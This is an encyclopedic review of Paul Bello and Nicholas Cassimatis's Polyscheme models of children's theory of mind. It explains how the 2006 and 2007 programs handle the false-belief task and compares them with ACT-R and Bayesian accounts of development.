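# Paul Bello and Nicholas Cassimatis's Polyscheme models of theory of mind

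## The false-belief task and the Polyscheme architecture

Theory of mind, also called mindreading, is the ability to predict and explain what people do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. In 2006 and 2007 Paul Bello, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and Nicholas Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, built two computer models of how young children become able to predict what someone will do when that person is mistaken about the facts. Perrin Bignoli, also of the Air Force laboratory, joined them for the second. Both models run in Polyscheme, a general reasoning system Cassimatis had designed earlier, and use its ability to reason about imagined situations instead of a module built specifically for reasoning about minds.

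Bello and Cassimatis (2006) began *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition* by complaining that psychologists had run many clever experiments on theory of mind but described the results in terms such as "belief", "representation" and "model", which each camp could read in its own way. A child who correctly predicts where a mistaken person will search might have a belief about that person's belief. Or, as the psychologist Josef Perner seemed to suggest, the child might have only an overall picture of how things stand for the other person, without thinking about individual beliefs at all. The experiments alone do not settle which is right, and no one can say how large a change the child has gone through without a definite account of the child's thinking before and after. Anyone who writes a program that does the task has to commit to an answer on both points, because a program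 must be precise to run.

### The false-belief task

The standard false-belief test comes from Wimmer and Perner's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983), in which children heard a story about a boy called Maxi. *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs* (Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis, 2007) uses a version in which Maxi puts his chocolate on the kitchen counter and goes outside to play. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a cabinet. The question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

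The right answer is the counter. To give it, a child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. Wimmer and Perner tried two stories of this kind on children aged three to nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since when the four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they had misremembered the original location in only about a fifth of the cases.

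Hundreds of variations followed. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled results from 178 studies and 591 experimental conditions in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at 44 months and about 75% at 56 months. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children did reliably worse than that up to 41 months and reliably better from 48 months.

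The scores below chance matter most for anyone building a model, because they show that three-year-olds are not simply guessing. They expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is, and a model of development has to produce that error as well as the later success. Wellman and colleagues found the same pattern whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say, and whether Maxi was a doll or a live person. Some changes, such as presenting the move as a deliberate trick on Maxi, improved scores, but they helped at all ages alike, so children still went from wrong to right as they got older. Children in some countries made this shift earlier than children in others.

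Bello and Cassimatis say children usually pass the false-belief task between the ages of three and a half and five. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers still think the ability develops in the preschool years, though some claim to find it in infants.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that children go through a genuine conceptual change in these years. The Polyscheme models give reason to question that inference. The age curve establishes that children's answers flip, and that the flip isn't caused by one badly designed test, but it doesn't show how much has to change inside a child to produce it.

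### Theory-theory and simulation theory

Most explanations of the flip belonged to one of two families. According to theory-theory, children understand people somewhat as scientists understand nature: they use a theory of belief, desire and intention to predict behaviour, and revise it when the predictions fail. Bello and colleagues spell out one principle such a theory would need, which is that a person who wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring *p* about, and has no conflicting wants or preferred strategy will try to bring about *q*. Given Maxi's wish for chocolate and his belief that reaching for the counter will get it, the principle predicts that he will try to reach for the counter. On this view, three-year-olds fail the task either because they lack the concept of a belief that can misrepresent the world or because they cannot yet process the information well enough to use that concept.

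Some theory-theorists think children don't work the theory out for themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Alan Leslie proposed an innate mechanism for attributing mental states that matures in the second year of life. By default, it attributes beliefs that match reality. To pass the false-belief task, a child must suppress this default, and the control process that does this is still immature at three.

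Bello and Cassimatis's main worry about theory-theory was that a working theory of human behaviour is a large body of knowledge, which children would have to acquire and adapt in a short time. In 2007 Bello and colleagues added two objections. They argued that if the theory consists of statements of the form "she believes that *p*", the child would seem to need new theory for every person she meets. They also noted that people attribute enormous numbers of beliefs to strangers. For example, anyone can make detailed predictions about the readers of a scientific paper without having met any of them.

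The objection about new people is weaker than it looks, because a principle with a variable in it ("if *x* wants *p* ...") covers everyone. Bello and Cassimatis wrote their own rules this way. The objection about strangers is stronger. A general principle connects Maxi's beliefs to his actions, but it does not specify the thousands of beliefs he holds, such as that chocolate is edible and that counters hold things up. A theory-theorist could add the assumption that other people believe whatever one believes oneself, barring evidence to the contrary. That would easily fill the gap, but it would also concede much to the rival view.

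The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed the rival view, simulation theory, in 1986. On this view, people predict what others will do by using their own minds as a model. They first generate pretend beliefs and desires to match the other person's. They then run these through their own decision-making and, instead of acting on the result, attribute it to the other person. They need no theory of how decisions work because they can use their own ability to make them. Development would then consist of getting better at imagining oneself in someone else's place.

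Critics of simulation theory point to cases in which people systematically mispredict others even though their own minds should have been good models. Bello and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The child knows that the chocolate is in the cabinet, so if she imagines being Maxi and keeps her own beliefs, she will imagine him looking there. To get the right answer, she must replace one of her beliefs and leave the rest alone, an operation they call an override. They write that it is unsatisfying to say that the child identifies with Maxi and "magically knows that the chocolate is on the counter". She needs to know something about when people can and cannot see things, which takes away some of simulation's appeal as a method that works with very little information.

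A simulation theorist can rightly reply that the override is just one more pretend input, but something has to select that input, and selecting it correctly is the whole false-belief task. In 2006, Bello and Cassimatis asked whether a fairly small amount of theory might be enough if other mechanisms let the child reuse what she already knows. To test this, they needed a system that could represent the kitchen in two incompatible ways at once.

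### Polyscheme

Polyscheme is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of computational mechanisms that its designer proposes as the basis for many mental abilities. To model a particular task, a modeller adds knowledge about it and changes the mechanisms as little as possible. Cassimatis introduced the system in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Polyscheme* (2002).

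Polyscheme's modules are called "specialists". Each one deals with some aspect of the world using its own data structures and algorithms. One specialist applies if-then rules to symbolic statements, another keeps track of when things are seen, and others may use neural networks or constraint graphs. Such different modules are hard to combine because, for example, a neural network can't use a rule system's internal records. Polyscheme coordinates them through a shared language of simple propositions and a single focus of attention. At each step, all the specialists evaluate the same proposition, and each supplies its own estimate of whether it is true. If the rule specialist is about to draw inferences from the assumption that the chocolate is on the counter, and a perceptual specialist has evidence against it, the conflict is detected at that step, before more inferences depend on the assumption.

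Bello and colleagues motivate this design with the Stroop effect. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, which suggests that reading and colour recognition run at the same time and interfere with each other. Visual attention also seems to bind information from different senses. They infer from these findings that a higher-level focus of attention integrates thought in general. Stroop interference is good evidence that several processes run at once, but much weaker evidence that all thinking passes through one proposition at a time.

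However different they are inside, all specialists perform the same set of common functions. Bello and colleagues name four:

- forward inference, or drawing conclusions from what is already known (the chocolate is in the cabinet, so it is not on the counter);
- subgoaling, or finding other questions whose answers would settle the one at hand;
- identity matching, or working out whether two things are one and the same (is the bar in the cabinet the one that lay on the counter?);
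- simulating alternative worlds, or working out what would hold if things were otherwise.

A rule system performs forward inference by matching conditions and adding conclusions, while a neural network does it by passing activation from input to output units. Because both count as the same function, Polyscheme can carry out a long piece of reasoning as a series of shifts of focus, with every specialist contributing to each one.

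Polyscheme is based on what Cassimatis calls the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which holds that a fairly small set of general mechanisms, properly integrated, can account for much or all of higher thought. The evolutionary argument for it is that our ancestors did not build microprocessors or sail yachts, so the mechanisms we use for these things must have served some older purpose. Bello and colleagues propose that this purpose was dealing with the physical world, which requires reasoning about time, space, causes, events, parts and wholes, the identity of objects and alternative situations. Before turning to theory of mind, Cassimatis used Polyscheme to reason about physical scenarios of the kind researchers show to infants, and used the same mechanisms to parse English sentences such as "The dog John bought bit him" in *Grammatical Processing Using the Mechanisms of Physical Inference*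 (2004).

The parser is a striking demonstration because grammar looks nothing like physics. But the evolutionary argument is weakest for other minds. Our ancestors always lived among other people, so natural selection had ample time to produce a mechanism just for predicting them, such as the module Leslie proposes, whereas microprocessors are too recent for this. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to try building theory of mind from general parts, but the models have to show whether it can be done.

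### Propositions and worlds

Bello and Cassimatis chose Polyscheme for two features: it can represent alternative states of affairs, and it combines reasoning with perception. Both depend on the notation. A proposition in Polyscheme has the form

*P*(*x*₀, ..., *x*ₙ, *t*, *w*)

and states that the relation *P* holds among the objects *x*₀ to *x*ₙ at time *t* in world *w*. A world is a state of affairs, real or imagined. The letter R in the last place stands for the real world as Polyscheme perceives it, and any other letter stands for a world that is hypothetical, past, future or contrary to fact. The letter E in the time slot stands for "eternity", the interval that contains all others.

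Each proposition has a truth value ⟨E+, E−⟩, where E+ is the evidence for it and E− is the evidence against it. Each part takes one of five grades: C (certain), L (very likely), l (likely), m (maybe) or ? (unknown). Bello and Cassimatis put the evidence against first in 2006, but this section uses the 2007 order for both models. In an example from the later paper, Likes(John, Mary, *t*, *w*) starts at ⟨m, m⟩, meaning that maybe John likes Mary and maybe he doesn't. Then someone finds a note in which John confides his affection to a friend, and the proposition for the next moment, *t*+1, gets ⟨C, ?⟩. Two grades have an advantage over a single probability because they distinguish no evidence at all, ⟨?, ?⟩, from some evidence on each side, ⟨m, m⟩.

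In the kitchen example, the chocolate is on the counter at time t1, and by t2 Maxi's mother has moved it to the cabinet. In an imagined world, *w*, she never touches it. If the model has a rule that objects very probably stay where they are, and another that nothing is in two places at once, the truth values are as follows.

| Proposition | Value in R | Value in *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Location(chocolate, counter, t1, ...) | ⟨C, ?⟩ | ⟨C, ?⟩ |
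| Location(chocolate, counter, t2, ...) | ⟨?, C⟩ | ⟨L, ?⟩ |
| Location(chocolate, cabinet, t2, ...) | ⟨C, ?⟩ | ⟨?, L⟩ |

At t2 the chocolate is on the counter in *w* and not on the counter in R. These propositions don't contradict each other because their last arguments differ. Nothing in the example refers to a mind, and the same device would work for planning a chess move or wondering what would have happened if the bus had been late.

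Nobody had to specify the first row, which places the chocolate on the counter in *w* at the start. Through what Bello and Cassimatis call inheritance, Polyscheme assumes that whatever is true in R is also true in other worlds, unless there is reason to think otherwise. This answers the objection about strangers, since an imagined world already contains all the model's information about chocolate, counters and mothers. But it also brings back the problem with simulation. In the example, the supposition that the mother left the chocolate alone stops *w* from inheriting its new location in the cabinet. If *w* is instead the kitchen as Maxi believes it to be, there is no such supposition, and unchecked inheritance copies the new location into Maxi's world. The model then gives the three-year-old's answer, that Maxi will look in the cabinet.

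## The 2006 model: another person's mind as an alternate world

To predict that Maxi will look on the counter, a model has to keep the chocolate's new location out of Maxi's world. Bello and Cassimatis looked for what the false-belief task has in common with two other classic tests. In the appearance-reality test, a child says what an object looks like and what it really is. In the Smarties test, a child opens a sweet tube, finds something unexpected, and says what she had thought was inside. In all three tests, the child must keep apart two states of affairs that may contradict each other. The false-belief and Smarties tests also require her to connect one of these states to a person. Finally, she needs some idea of how events such as seeing change what the person believes.

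Polyscheme could already represent contradictory states of affairs as separate worlds. The 2006 model, Polyscheme/ToM, adds a small theory of perception and a way to connect a world to a person.

### MindOf and the six rules

A relation called MindOf connects a person to a world. If John thinks that the chair is in front of the piano, the model contains two propositions:

MindOf(*w*, John, t, R)

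FrontOf(chair, piano, t, *w*)

The first is the fact, in the real world R, that the world *w* is John's mind. The second is an ordinary fact about furniture that holds in *w* and doesn't mention John. The model contains no proposition of the form "John believes that the chair is in front of the piano".

MindOf also changes how inheritance works. Facts that are certain in R stay certain in an ordinary alternative world, but they enter a world that represents someone's mind only as likely. A rule that reaches a conclusion about the person with certainty can therefore outweigh a copied fact.

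For the cookie version of the false-belief task, Bello and Cassimatis wrote six rules. In English they are roughly:

1. If, in some world, a person wants a thing of a certain kind and a thing of that kind is at a certain place, then in that world the person searches there.
2. If a person can't perceive locations at some time, then perception at that time adds no locations to the world that is the person's mind. (The printed rule covers any attribute, not only location.)
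3. A person wearing a blindfold can't perceive locations.
4. An object that is at a place at one time is probably still there later.
5. Perceiving an object at time t1 puts it at place p3, unless rule 2 blocks this.
6. Perceiving an object at time t4 puts it at place p4, unless rule 2 blocks this.

The last two rules are oddly specific because the modellers wrote the cookie's two positions into them. Under a general rule, a person who sees an object at a place would know it is there, whatever the place and time.

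### The cookie task step by step

In the task, a cookie starts in one jar and someone moves it to another while Susan can't see. Bello and Cassimatis blindfold Susan instead of sending her out of the room, assume that she knows where the cookie starts and that the model has this information too, and ignore that jars hide their contents.

Their printed program and their explanation of it contain small slips, so the steps below are a reconstruction. The program calls the person "susan" everywhere except in the line about what she wants, where she is "Sue". Rule 4 has a variable for a person where it needs one for a place. The explanation calls rule 4 the third rule, and the timetable in the text takes the blindfold off at t4, while the program keeps it on until after t5. With the names corrected and the program's own timetable, the inference runs like this:

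1. At t1 the cookie is in view and Susan has no blindfold on. By rule 5, the cookie is certainly at p3 in R. In Susan's world, *w*, it is likely to be at p3.
2. From t2 to t5 Susan wears the blindfold. By rule 3 she can't perceive locations, so by rule 2 perception adds no locations to *w* at those times.
3. At t4 the cookie is in view again, now in its new place. By rule 6 it is certainly at p4 in R, but rule 6 can't fire in *w*.
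4. At t6 the blindfold is off and the model considers where the cookie is in *w*. Rule 4 carries the old location forward from t1. The new location conflicts with it, and the model drops the new one.
5. In *w*, Susan wants a cookie at t6. By rule 1 she searches at p3, which is the correct answer.

The third step shows why the weakened copying matters. The program records that the cookie is perceived at t4 but not who perceives it, so when this fact is copied into *w*, it means that Susan sees the cookie in its new place. The model also copies the fact that nothing blocks perception at t4, which is true of the model itself. If that fact had entered *w* as certain, it would have contradicted the conclusion of rule 2. Because it enters only as likely, rule 2's conclusion overrides it.

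Step 4 is harder to follow. Blocking rule 6 stops the model from working out the new location in *w*, but it doesn't obviously stop the model from copying that location from R. Both locations would then be likely in *w*, and no printed rule determines which one the model keeps, or even prevents a cookie from being in two places. The old location may have extra support, because rule 5 can fire in *w* at t1. Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, suggest another explanation. They describe Polyscheme as looking up a proposition in the parent world only when it has no truth value in the imagined one. If persistence has already placed the cookie at p3 in *w*, and so ruled out p4, the model has nothing left to look up. Either explanation gives the right prediction, but the 2006 paper does not explain this step, which is the decisive one in the task.

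Rules 2 and 4 also have different effects. Blocking perception alone would make Susan ignorant, like the blindfolded John in another of the paper's examples, who has no firm idea where his coat is after someone carries it out of the room. Susan has a false belief because persistence carries forward the last location she knew. A child could understand that Susan hasn't seen the move and still have no idea where she will look.

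Bello and Cassimatis paraphrase rule 1 as saying that a person searches where the object is "in his mind", but the printed rule doesn't mention MindOf and applies in any world, including R. It gives the right answer because they entered Susan's desire in *w*. If they had entered it in R, where it is surely also true that she wants a cookie, the rule would have concluded that she searches the cookie's real location. The conclusion that she searches at p3 also holds only in *w*, although the experimenter asks what she will do in the real kitchen. A rule that matched the paraphrase would take the desire from R and the location from *w*, use MindOf to connect the two, and put the search in R. Such a rule is easy to write, but it is the part of the model that would relate a mind to an action.

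### The three-year-old and the marker task

Bello and Cassimatis get their three-year-old by taking the worlds and MindOf away. What is left is a single rule about the real world:

Wants(kind, person, t, R) + Category(object, kind, E, R) + Location(object, place, t, R) + Perceive(person, place, t′, R) + Before(t′, t, E, R) → SearchesAt(person, place, t, R)

So a person who wants something will search a place if the thing is there now and the person perceived that place earlier.

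They tried this rule on a story from the third experiment in a 1988 article by the psychologists Henry Wellman and Karen Bartsch. On her way to work, Susan sees a black marker on the kitchen table. The experimenter tells the child that there is another marker on a shelf in the living room, which Susan hasn't seen. When asked where Susan will look when she comes home and wants a marker, three-year-olds tend to say the kitchen table, which Wellman and Bartsch took as evidence that they already reason about beliefs. The model gives the same answer in one step, without any reference to Susan's mind. Both markers are where they were, and Susan perceived only the one on the table, so she searches there.

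This is the most persuasive result in the paper. In the marker story, Susan doesn't know about the second marker but has no false beliefs, so the story closely resembles a false-belief task without being one. A child can get the answer from what Susan has seen and where things are.

Josef Perner had already raised objections of this kind to Wellman and Bartsch, proposing three ways in which children might have answered their questions without understanding belief. In *Three-year-olds understand belief*, Wellman and Bartsch (1989) conceded that these alternatives could explain the answers to many of the tasks, but argued that none of them explained the whole set, whereas an understanding of belief would. The same reply works against the one-rule model. In some of their stories, the child is told only what a character thinks, and nothing about what the character has seen. The rule requires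 a perception, so it would make no prediction there. The model shows that the marker story is weak evidence for an understanding of belief, but it doesn't explain the other stories.

A model of a three-year-old also has to fail the cookie task as three-year-olds do, by predicting that Susan will go to the cookie's new place. Bello and Cassimatis don't print a run of the rule on that task. Working through it by hand shows that the result depends on what "Perceive" means. If Susan must have seen the cookie at the place, the rule makes no prediction, because she saw the cookie only at p3, it is now at p4, and no place meets both conditions. If she need only have seen the place, p4 qualifies, because both jars were in view at the start, and the rule produces the typical error. But that reading causes trouble with the marker, since Susan has presumably seen her own living-room shelf before.

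The English paraphrase is worse. Under it, someone who wants an object and sees it at a place will search there, with no condition that the object be there now. Susan saw the cookie at p3, so she would search p3, which is the four-year-old's answer.

| Version of the three-year-old rule | Cookie task | Marker task |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rule, if Susan must have seen the object there | No prediction | Table |
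| Formal rule, if she need only have seen the place | New place, the typical error | Table, and also the shelf if she has ever seen it |
| English paraphrase, if she may have seen the object earlier | Old place, the correct answer | Table |

A fallback rule would fix most of this by predicting that people will go where the object really is when nothing else yields a prediction. With this rule, the first version would give the new jar in the cookie task and the table in the marker task, as three-year-olds do. But the rule would also be another assumption about three-year-olds, and the comparison with four-year-olds would have to include it.

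### Belief under another name

Bello and Cassimatis conclude that a child can pass the false-belief task without explicitly reasoning about beliefs. Susan's world contains the cookie itself, in a different jar, rather than a belief about the cookie. On their account, a four-year-old needs to recognise states of affairs, people and a relation between them, but doesn't need the concept of a belief.

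One could object that this just renames belief. MindOf(*w*, Susan, E, R) and Location(cookie, p3, t6, *w*) together serve most of the functions of "Susan believes that the cookie is at p3". They can differ from reality, they depend on what Susan saw, and they combine with her desire to predict an action. Bello (2011), in *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection*, later describes propositions in another person's simulated world as the model's beliefs about that person's beliefs. Wellman and colleagues also found that children do just as well when the experimenter asks what someone will think. A child who answers that question by checking where the cookie is in Susan's world is using that world to say what Susan believes.

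Still, the model can't treat a belief as a thing with properties of its own, which is part of what many theorists had in mind when they credited four-year-olds with a concept of belief. It has no propositions about Susan's belief being false, how she came to have it, or Maxi having the same one. The program shows that Perner's overall picture of how things stand for another person is enough to predict where Susan will search. So the claim is right if "representing beliefs" means picking out individual beliefs and thinking about them as beliefs. But if it means keeping track of how the world is according to Susan, the model does represent beliefs and must do so to pass.

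### How much changes at four

The other main claim is that children change little between ages three and four. Bello and Cassimatis propose that the child acquires one rule about perception, modifies the rule that leads from desire to action, and begins to use imagined worlds to represent minds. They don't consider the ability to imagine worlds new, because there is separate evidence that young children can reason about imaginary situations.

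Counting rules is a shaky way to measure conceptual change. The program for the cookie task has six rules and the program for the marker task has one, but Bello and Cassimatis don't say which of the other rules a three-year-old already has. The count also leaves out the special kind of inheritance for minds. More importantly, a profound change can be short to write down. Using an imagined world to stand for how things are according to somebody else is close to what Wellman and colleagues mean by a conceptual change. The model makes it plausible that the new concept needs little new machinery, which is relevant to the worry that children have too much theory to learn in too short a time, but it doesn't show that there was no conceptual change. Within a year, Bello and colleagues had changed their own explanation to one in which three-year-olds have all the knowledge they need and fail because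 of attention.

Bello and Cassimatis wrote one program for the three-year-old and another for the four-year-old, but the 2006 model does not explain how a child gets from one to the other. The blog post *The lingering appeal of knowledge* (2016) argues that some models of this development explain little because they effectively stipulate the shift in rules, a criticism that also applies to the 2006 model. The post favors a neural network described by Berthiaume, Shultz and Onishi in *A constructivist connectionist model of transitions on false-belief tasks* (2013), which gradually learns to predict where someone will reach, at first as if that person knew everything.

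The modellers also supplied the tie between Susan and *w*, the cookie's two positions, and the world in which she has her desire. The program's success on the task is therefore unsurprising and isn't evidence that children work this way. It can still refute a claim about what the task requires. For example, a program that passes without a concept of belief as a representation is a counterexample to the claim that no one can pass without one, whoever wrote its rules. The marker result supports the same kind of argument more strongly because it doesn't depend on the gaps in the cookie program.

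### The dispute over data fit

Bello and Cassimatis did not compare any of this with children's scores. Each of their model's two versions gives a fixed answer, and the model produces no percentages to compare with the age curve.

This was a deliberate position. At the same 2006 conference, Cassimatis spoke at a symposium on how to judge models of human-level intelligence, with Bello as discussant. The organisers' summary, *Building and Evaluating Models of Human-Level Intelligence* (Forbus, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2006), points out that for many human abilities, such as conversation, no known algorithm performed as well as people. The organisers asked whether it was premature to run experiments to choose between models when no model could yet do the job. Cassimatis listed other uses for models, including narrowing what researchers infer from children's behaviour in a particular task, as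 the marker model does.

Cassimatis, Bello and Pat Langley, an artificial intelligence researcher, set out the position at length in a 2008 article. They proposed three questions to ask of a model of higher thought: how well it can reason, solve problems, converse and learn compared with people, in how wide a range of situations it can do so, and how few mechanisms it needs. They granted that fitting experimental data is useful for some purposes, but argued that a good fit doesn't answer any of these questions, since a model can match a curve from one experiment and be useless for everything else.

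They have a point about what a model's fit to data can prove. *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* (Gamboa, 2023) argues that fitting a model to behaviour isn't, on its own, strong evidence for any cognitive process. But the argument from missing algorithms doesn't apply to this task. Conversation was beyond every program in 2006, whereas choosing between two jars is easy and many mechanisms can do it. The symposium summary says that the problem with such simple tasks is to find out which mechanism the mind uses, which requires data. At the same symposium, Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT said that a model should ideally show human-level competence and make strong, testable predictions with few free parameters.

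The model's record is mixed by the 2008 standards. It does best on breadth, since Polyscheme also handles physical reasoning and grammar, and Bello and Cassimatis report modelling the appearance-reality and Smarties tests with it. It is also parsimonious if one counts only what they added to the architecture. Its ability is limited, since Rule 6 would have to change if the model detected the cookie in its new place at t5 instead of t4, and Bello and Cassimatis call their rule for predicting action preliminary. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* warns that the best solution to a single narrow task may differ from one that handles many tasks together. This supports the demand for breadth, but it also counts against the model's rules, which were written for one story about two jars.

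In *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (2010), Hiatt and Trafton of the US Naval Research Laboratory cite the 2008 article and agree that a match with data doesn't guarantee that a model is psychologically right. But they still prefer models that both perform the task and fit the data. Their model runs in ACT-R, an architecture that combines if-then rules with numerical strengths for memories. When asked where Sally thinks her marble is, the model first retrieves the marble's real location, which is the strongest memory. A mature version then checks whether Sally knows about that location and, if she doesn't, selects the strongest alternative that she does know about. The model learns to make this check through reward and punishment. A number called the selection parameter sets how often the check can succeed. It rises from 0.5 at about age two to 0.8 at 44 months and 0.95 at 68 months.

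The resulting curve looks much like the one Wellman and colleagues found in children. The match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Hiatt and Trafton decided how many practice trials make up a year of childhood after comparing their results with the children's. They also count it in the model's favour that age explains 51% of the variance in its scores, against 39% in the children's. But those figures measure how closely each set of scores follows age, not how well the model predicts the children's scores.

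The ACT-R model does make a falsifiable prediction. With a selection parameter of 0.8, even a model that has learned to check will err on about one attempt in five, so the same child should sometimes pass and sometimes fail during the transition. In the 2006 model, a child either represents Susan's world or doesn't, and should answer consistently before and after the change. Both models can produce the same smooth group average if children in the 2006 model change at different ages. Testing the same children many times over a few months would help distinguish the models.

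## The 2007 model: imagining oneself as the other and learning where to attend

The 2006 program gave the right answer without making clear why the cookie's new location drops out of Susan's world. In the 2007 model, dropping it is a skill that comes with practice, and Bello and colleagues think children acquire it between the ages of three and four. They gave up the idea that four-year-olds have rules that three-year-olds lack. Children of both ages now use the same five rules, which in English are roughly:

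1. If someone has a line of sight on an object, she knows where it is.
2. An object that is at one place is not at any other place.
3. An object that is somewhere now will most probably be there at the next moment.
4. Someone who has a line of sight on an object now will most likely still have it at the next moment.
5. If someone wants an object and knows where it is, she will reach for it there.

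The rules don't refer to specific jars or times, so unlike the 2006 rules, they would work for any object that moves from one place to another.

### Imagining being Sue

The tie between a person and a world also changed. Instead of labelling a world as Sue's mind, the model imagines being her. As soon as Polyscheme focuses on the proposition that Sue is an agent, it creates a world *w* in which this is true:

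Same(self, Sue, E, *w*)

Here "self" is the model. The idea comes from the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis that people are born treating others as equivalent to themselves. Evidence for it includes newborns who copy a caregiver's facial gestures within an hour of birth. As in the 2006 model, what is certain in the real world enters *w* with slightly less certainty.

If self and Sue were strictly identical, they would share all their properties, but Sue is outside while self is in the kitchen. The model therefore needs a mechanism that makes exceptions to the identity. Bello and colleagues list this as one of three additions to Polyscheme's mechanisms for physical reasoning, along with detecting people and tracking lines of sight. They doubt that these are really additions, because a child also needs exceptions to identity in pretend play, and detecting agents could narrow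 the search when she tracks a moving object. They give no such example for lines of sight, which the false-belief task depends on most.

In their version of the task, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside, and the cookie then moves to jar B. The program has to work out where Sue thinks the cookie is:

1. At t1 self and Sue both have a line of sight on the cookie in jar A. The location is certain in R and a little less certain in *w*.
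2. By rules 3 and 4, the cookie is probably still in jar A at t2, and the lines of sight probably continue. These conclusions hold in *w* too.
3. Sue goes outside, and self sees the cookie move to jar B. The proposition about its location doesn't carry anyone's name, so nothing marks it as self's knowledge rather than Sue's. A model that stops here answers "jar B", as a three-year-old does.
4. A specialist notices that self's line of sight and Sue's no longer match, although self and Sue are the same in *w*. The focus of attention moves to Sue's line of sight, and the model infers the location again. The answer is now jar A.

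The paper doesn't spell out the second inference in step 4. Presumably Sue last saw the cookie in jar A, rule 3 carries that location forward, and rule 2 excludes jar B. None of the five rules covers the loss of line of sight when someone leaves a room, so the line-of-sight mechanism has to supply it, even though rule 4 weighs against it.

### How the model learns to refocus

Polyscheme's associative learner records which propositions are true whenever the model acts or predicts an action in an imagined world. When a prediction is wrong, the learner associates the propositions that were true at the time with error, and over many errors it builds a ranked list of them. The list goes to a conflict resolver. If propositions on the list conflict and one of them names someone other than self, the resolver moves the focus of attention to that one. After enough wrong predictions about where Sue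 thinks the cookie is, the model learns to attend to lines of sight.

So the model learns only which kind of proposition to watch. The policy of siding with the other person when the two views conflict is built in, and it accounts for most of the model's success. That policy could be written as a sixth rule: where Sue's view differs from mine, use hers to predict what she will do. A theory-theorist would say that three-year-olds lack exactly this piece of theory. The claim that they have all the knowledge they need therefore depends partly on whether the modeller builds the policy in or writes it as a rule.

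If three-year-olds lack only a habit of attention, a strong reminder of what Sue saw should help them much more than it helps five-year-olds, who attend to it anyway. In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, the task changes that raised scores did so equally at all ages. This is mild evidence against the attention account, though few of those changes were reminders of this kind.

Bello and colleagues don't report a learning curve, say how many wrong predictions the change takes, or compare the model's results with children's scores. To explain why children succeed so late, they suggest that young children seldom need to compare their own line of sight with someone else's to predict an action. They consider the objection that infants spend a lot of time following other people's gaze, but say it is unclear how those episodes bear on predicting actions. The model can't predict the age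 at which children succeed without a count of how often two-year-olds encounter someone searching in the wrong place.

Bello and Guarini later made the override into a single general rule. In a world where self and the other person are the same, if *P* holds of self but not of the other person, then *P* stops holding of self in that world. The new conclusion overrides *P*, which entered the world with reduced certainty. For its own current beliefs, the model uses a world in which self is the same as self. Nothing needs overriding there, and the beliefs enter with full certainty. Bello and Guarini offer this as a reason why people feel surer about their own minds than about other people's. The rule applies to every difference the model detects, so the model doesn't need to learn a list of differences to watch for. But another part of the system must first find that *P* doesn't hold of the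 other person.

### The Bayesian rival

Bello and colleagues discuss one competing model of the change between ages three and four. *Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Goodman, Baker and colleagues, 2006) treats the child as a rational scientist who has two theories and gradually shifts from one to the other. Bello and colleagues call it the only earlier work on the change, but Berthiaume and colleagues list two earlier models, both less interesting, from 2000 and 2002, in which the modellers produced the change by adjusting a number by hand.

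Under the simpler theory, a person's belief always equals the state of the world. Goodman and colleagues call a child who holds it a copy theorist. Under the richer theory, that of the perspective theorist, the belief equals the state of the world only if the person could see what happened. If she couldn't, she keeps her old belief with probability 1 − γ, where γ covers all the ways she might have found out, such as a sister telling her. Both theories also allow a small probability ε that she wants something other than her toy, in which case she is equally likely to go to either place. When the toy has moved unseen, the probabilities are:

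- copy theorist: she goes to the new place with probability 1 − ε/2;
- perspective theorist: she goes to the old place with probability (1 − ε)(1 − γ) + ε/2.

With the average values of ε and γ that Goodman and colleagues assumed, about 0.09 and 0.17, a copy theorist gives the unexpected search a probability of about 5%, and a perspective theorist gives it about 20%. A surprise therefore counts more heavily against the copy theory. The child weighs the theories by the log of their odds given her experience *X*:

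log [*P*(perspective | *X*) / *P*(copy | *X*)]

The printed formula has a stray minus sign. Bayesian inference favours the copy theory at first, because it penalises the perspective theory for its extra parameter γ. Each simulated batch of experience has 27 episodes. In 20 the person sees the move, in six she doesn't see it but goes to the right place anyway, and in one she has a false belief and goes to the wrong place. As batches accumulate, the evidence from the rare false beliefs outweighs the penalty, and inference favours the perspective theory instead.

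Goodman and colleagues also tested 49 three- and four-year-olds, reading them a standard false-belief story and a "psychic" one, in which the character goes straight to the object's new place without having seen it move. Of the 45 who passed a memory check, 15 predicted both times that the character would look in the new place, 20 predicted the old place both times, and ten changed their prediction between the stories. All ten switched from the copy theorist's answer (the new place) to the perspective theorist's (the old place) after an ending that contradicted their first prediction. No child switched the other way after the psychic ending.

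Bello and colleagues' first objection to this model is that even the copy theorist's network contains a variable for belief, although theory-theorists say that the concept of belief is what changes. This is partly a disagreement about the word "belief", because beliefs as a copy theorist understands them can't be false, and theory-theorists think the child learns that they can be. A better objection is that children understand very early that what people see affects what they know, so adding visual access to the network shouldn't explain success at age four. Goodman and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that access probably determines whether someone knows or is ignorant even in the earlier theory. The last objection is that representing beliefs about beliefs about beliefs would require copying the whole network each time. Polyscheme could instead put one world inside another,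 but the 2007 paper gives no example of this.

The two accounts are more similar than the argument between them makes them seem. In both, the child starts with everything she needs, and wrong predictions lead her to consider what the other person could see. Goodman and colleagues admit that their learner only has to choose between two theories it already has.

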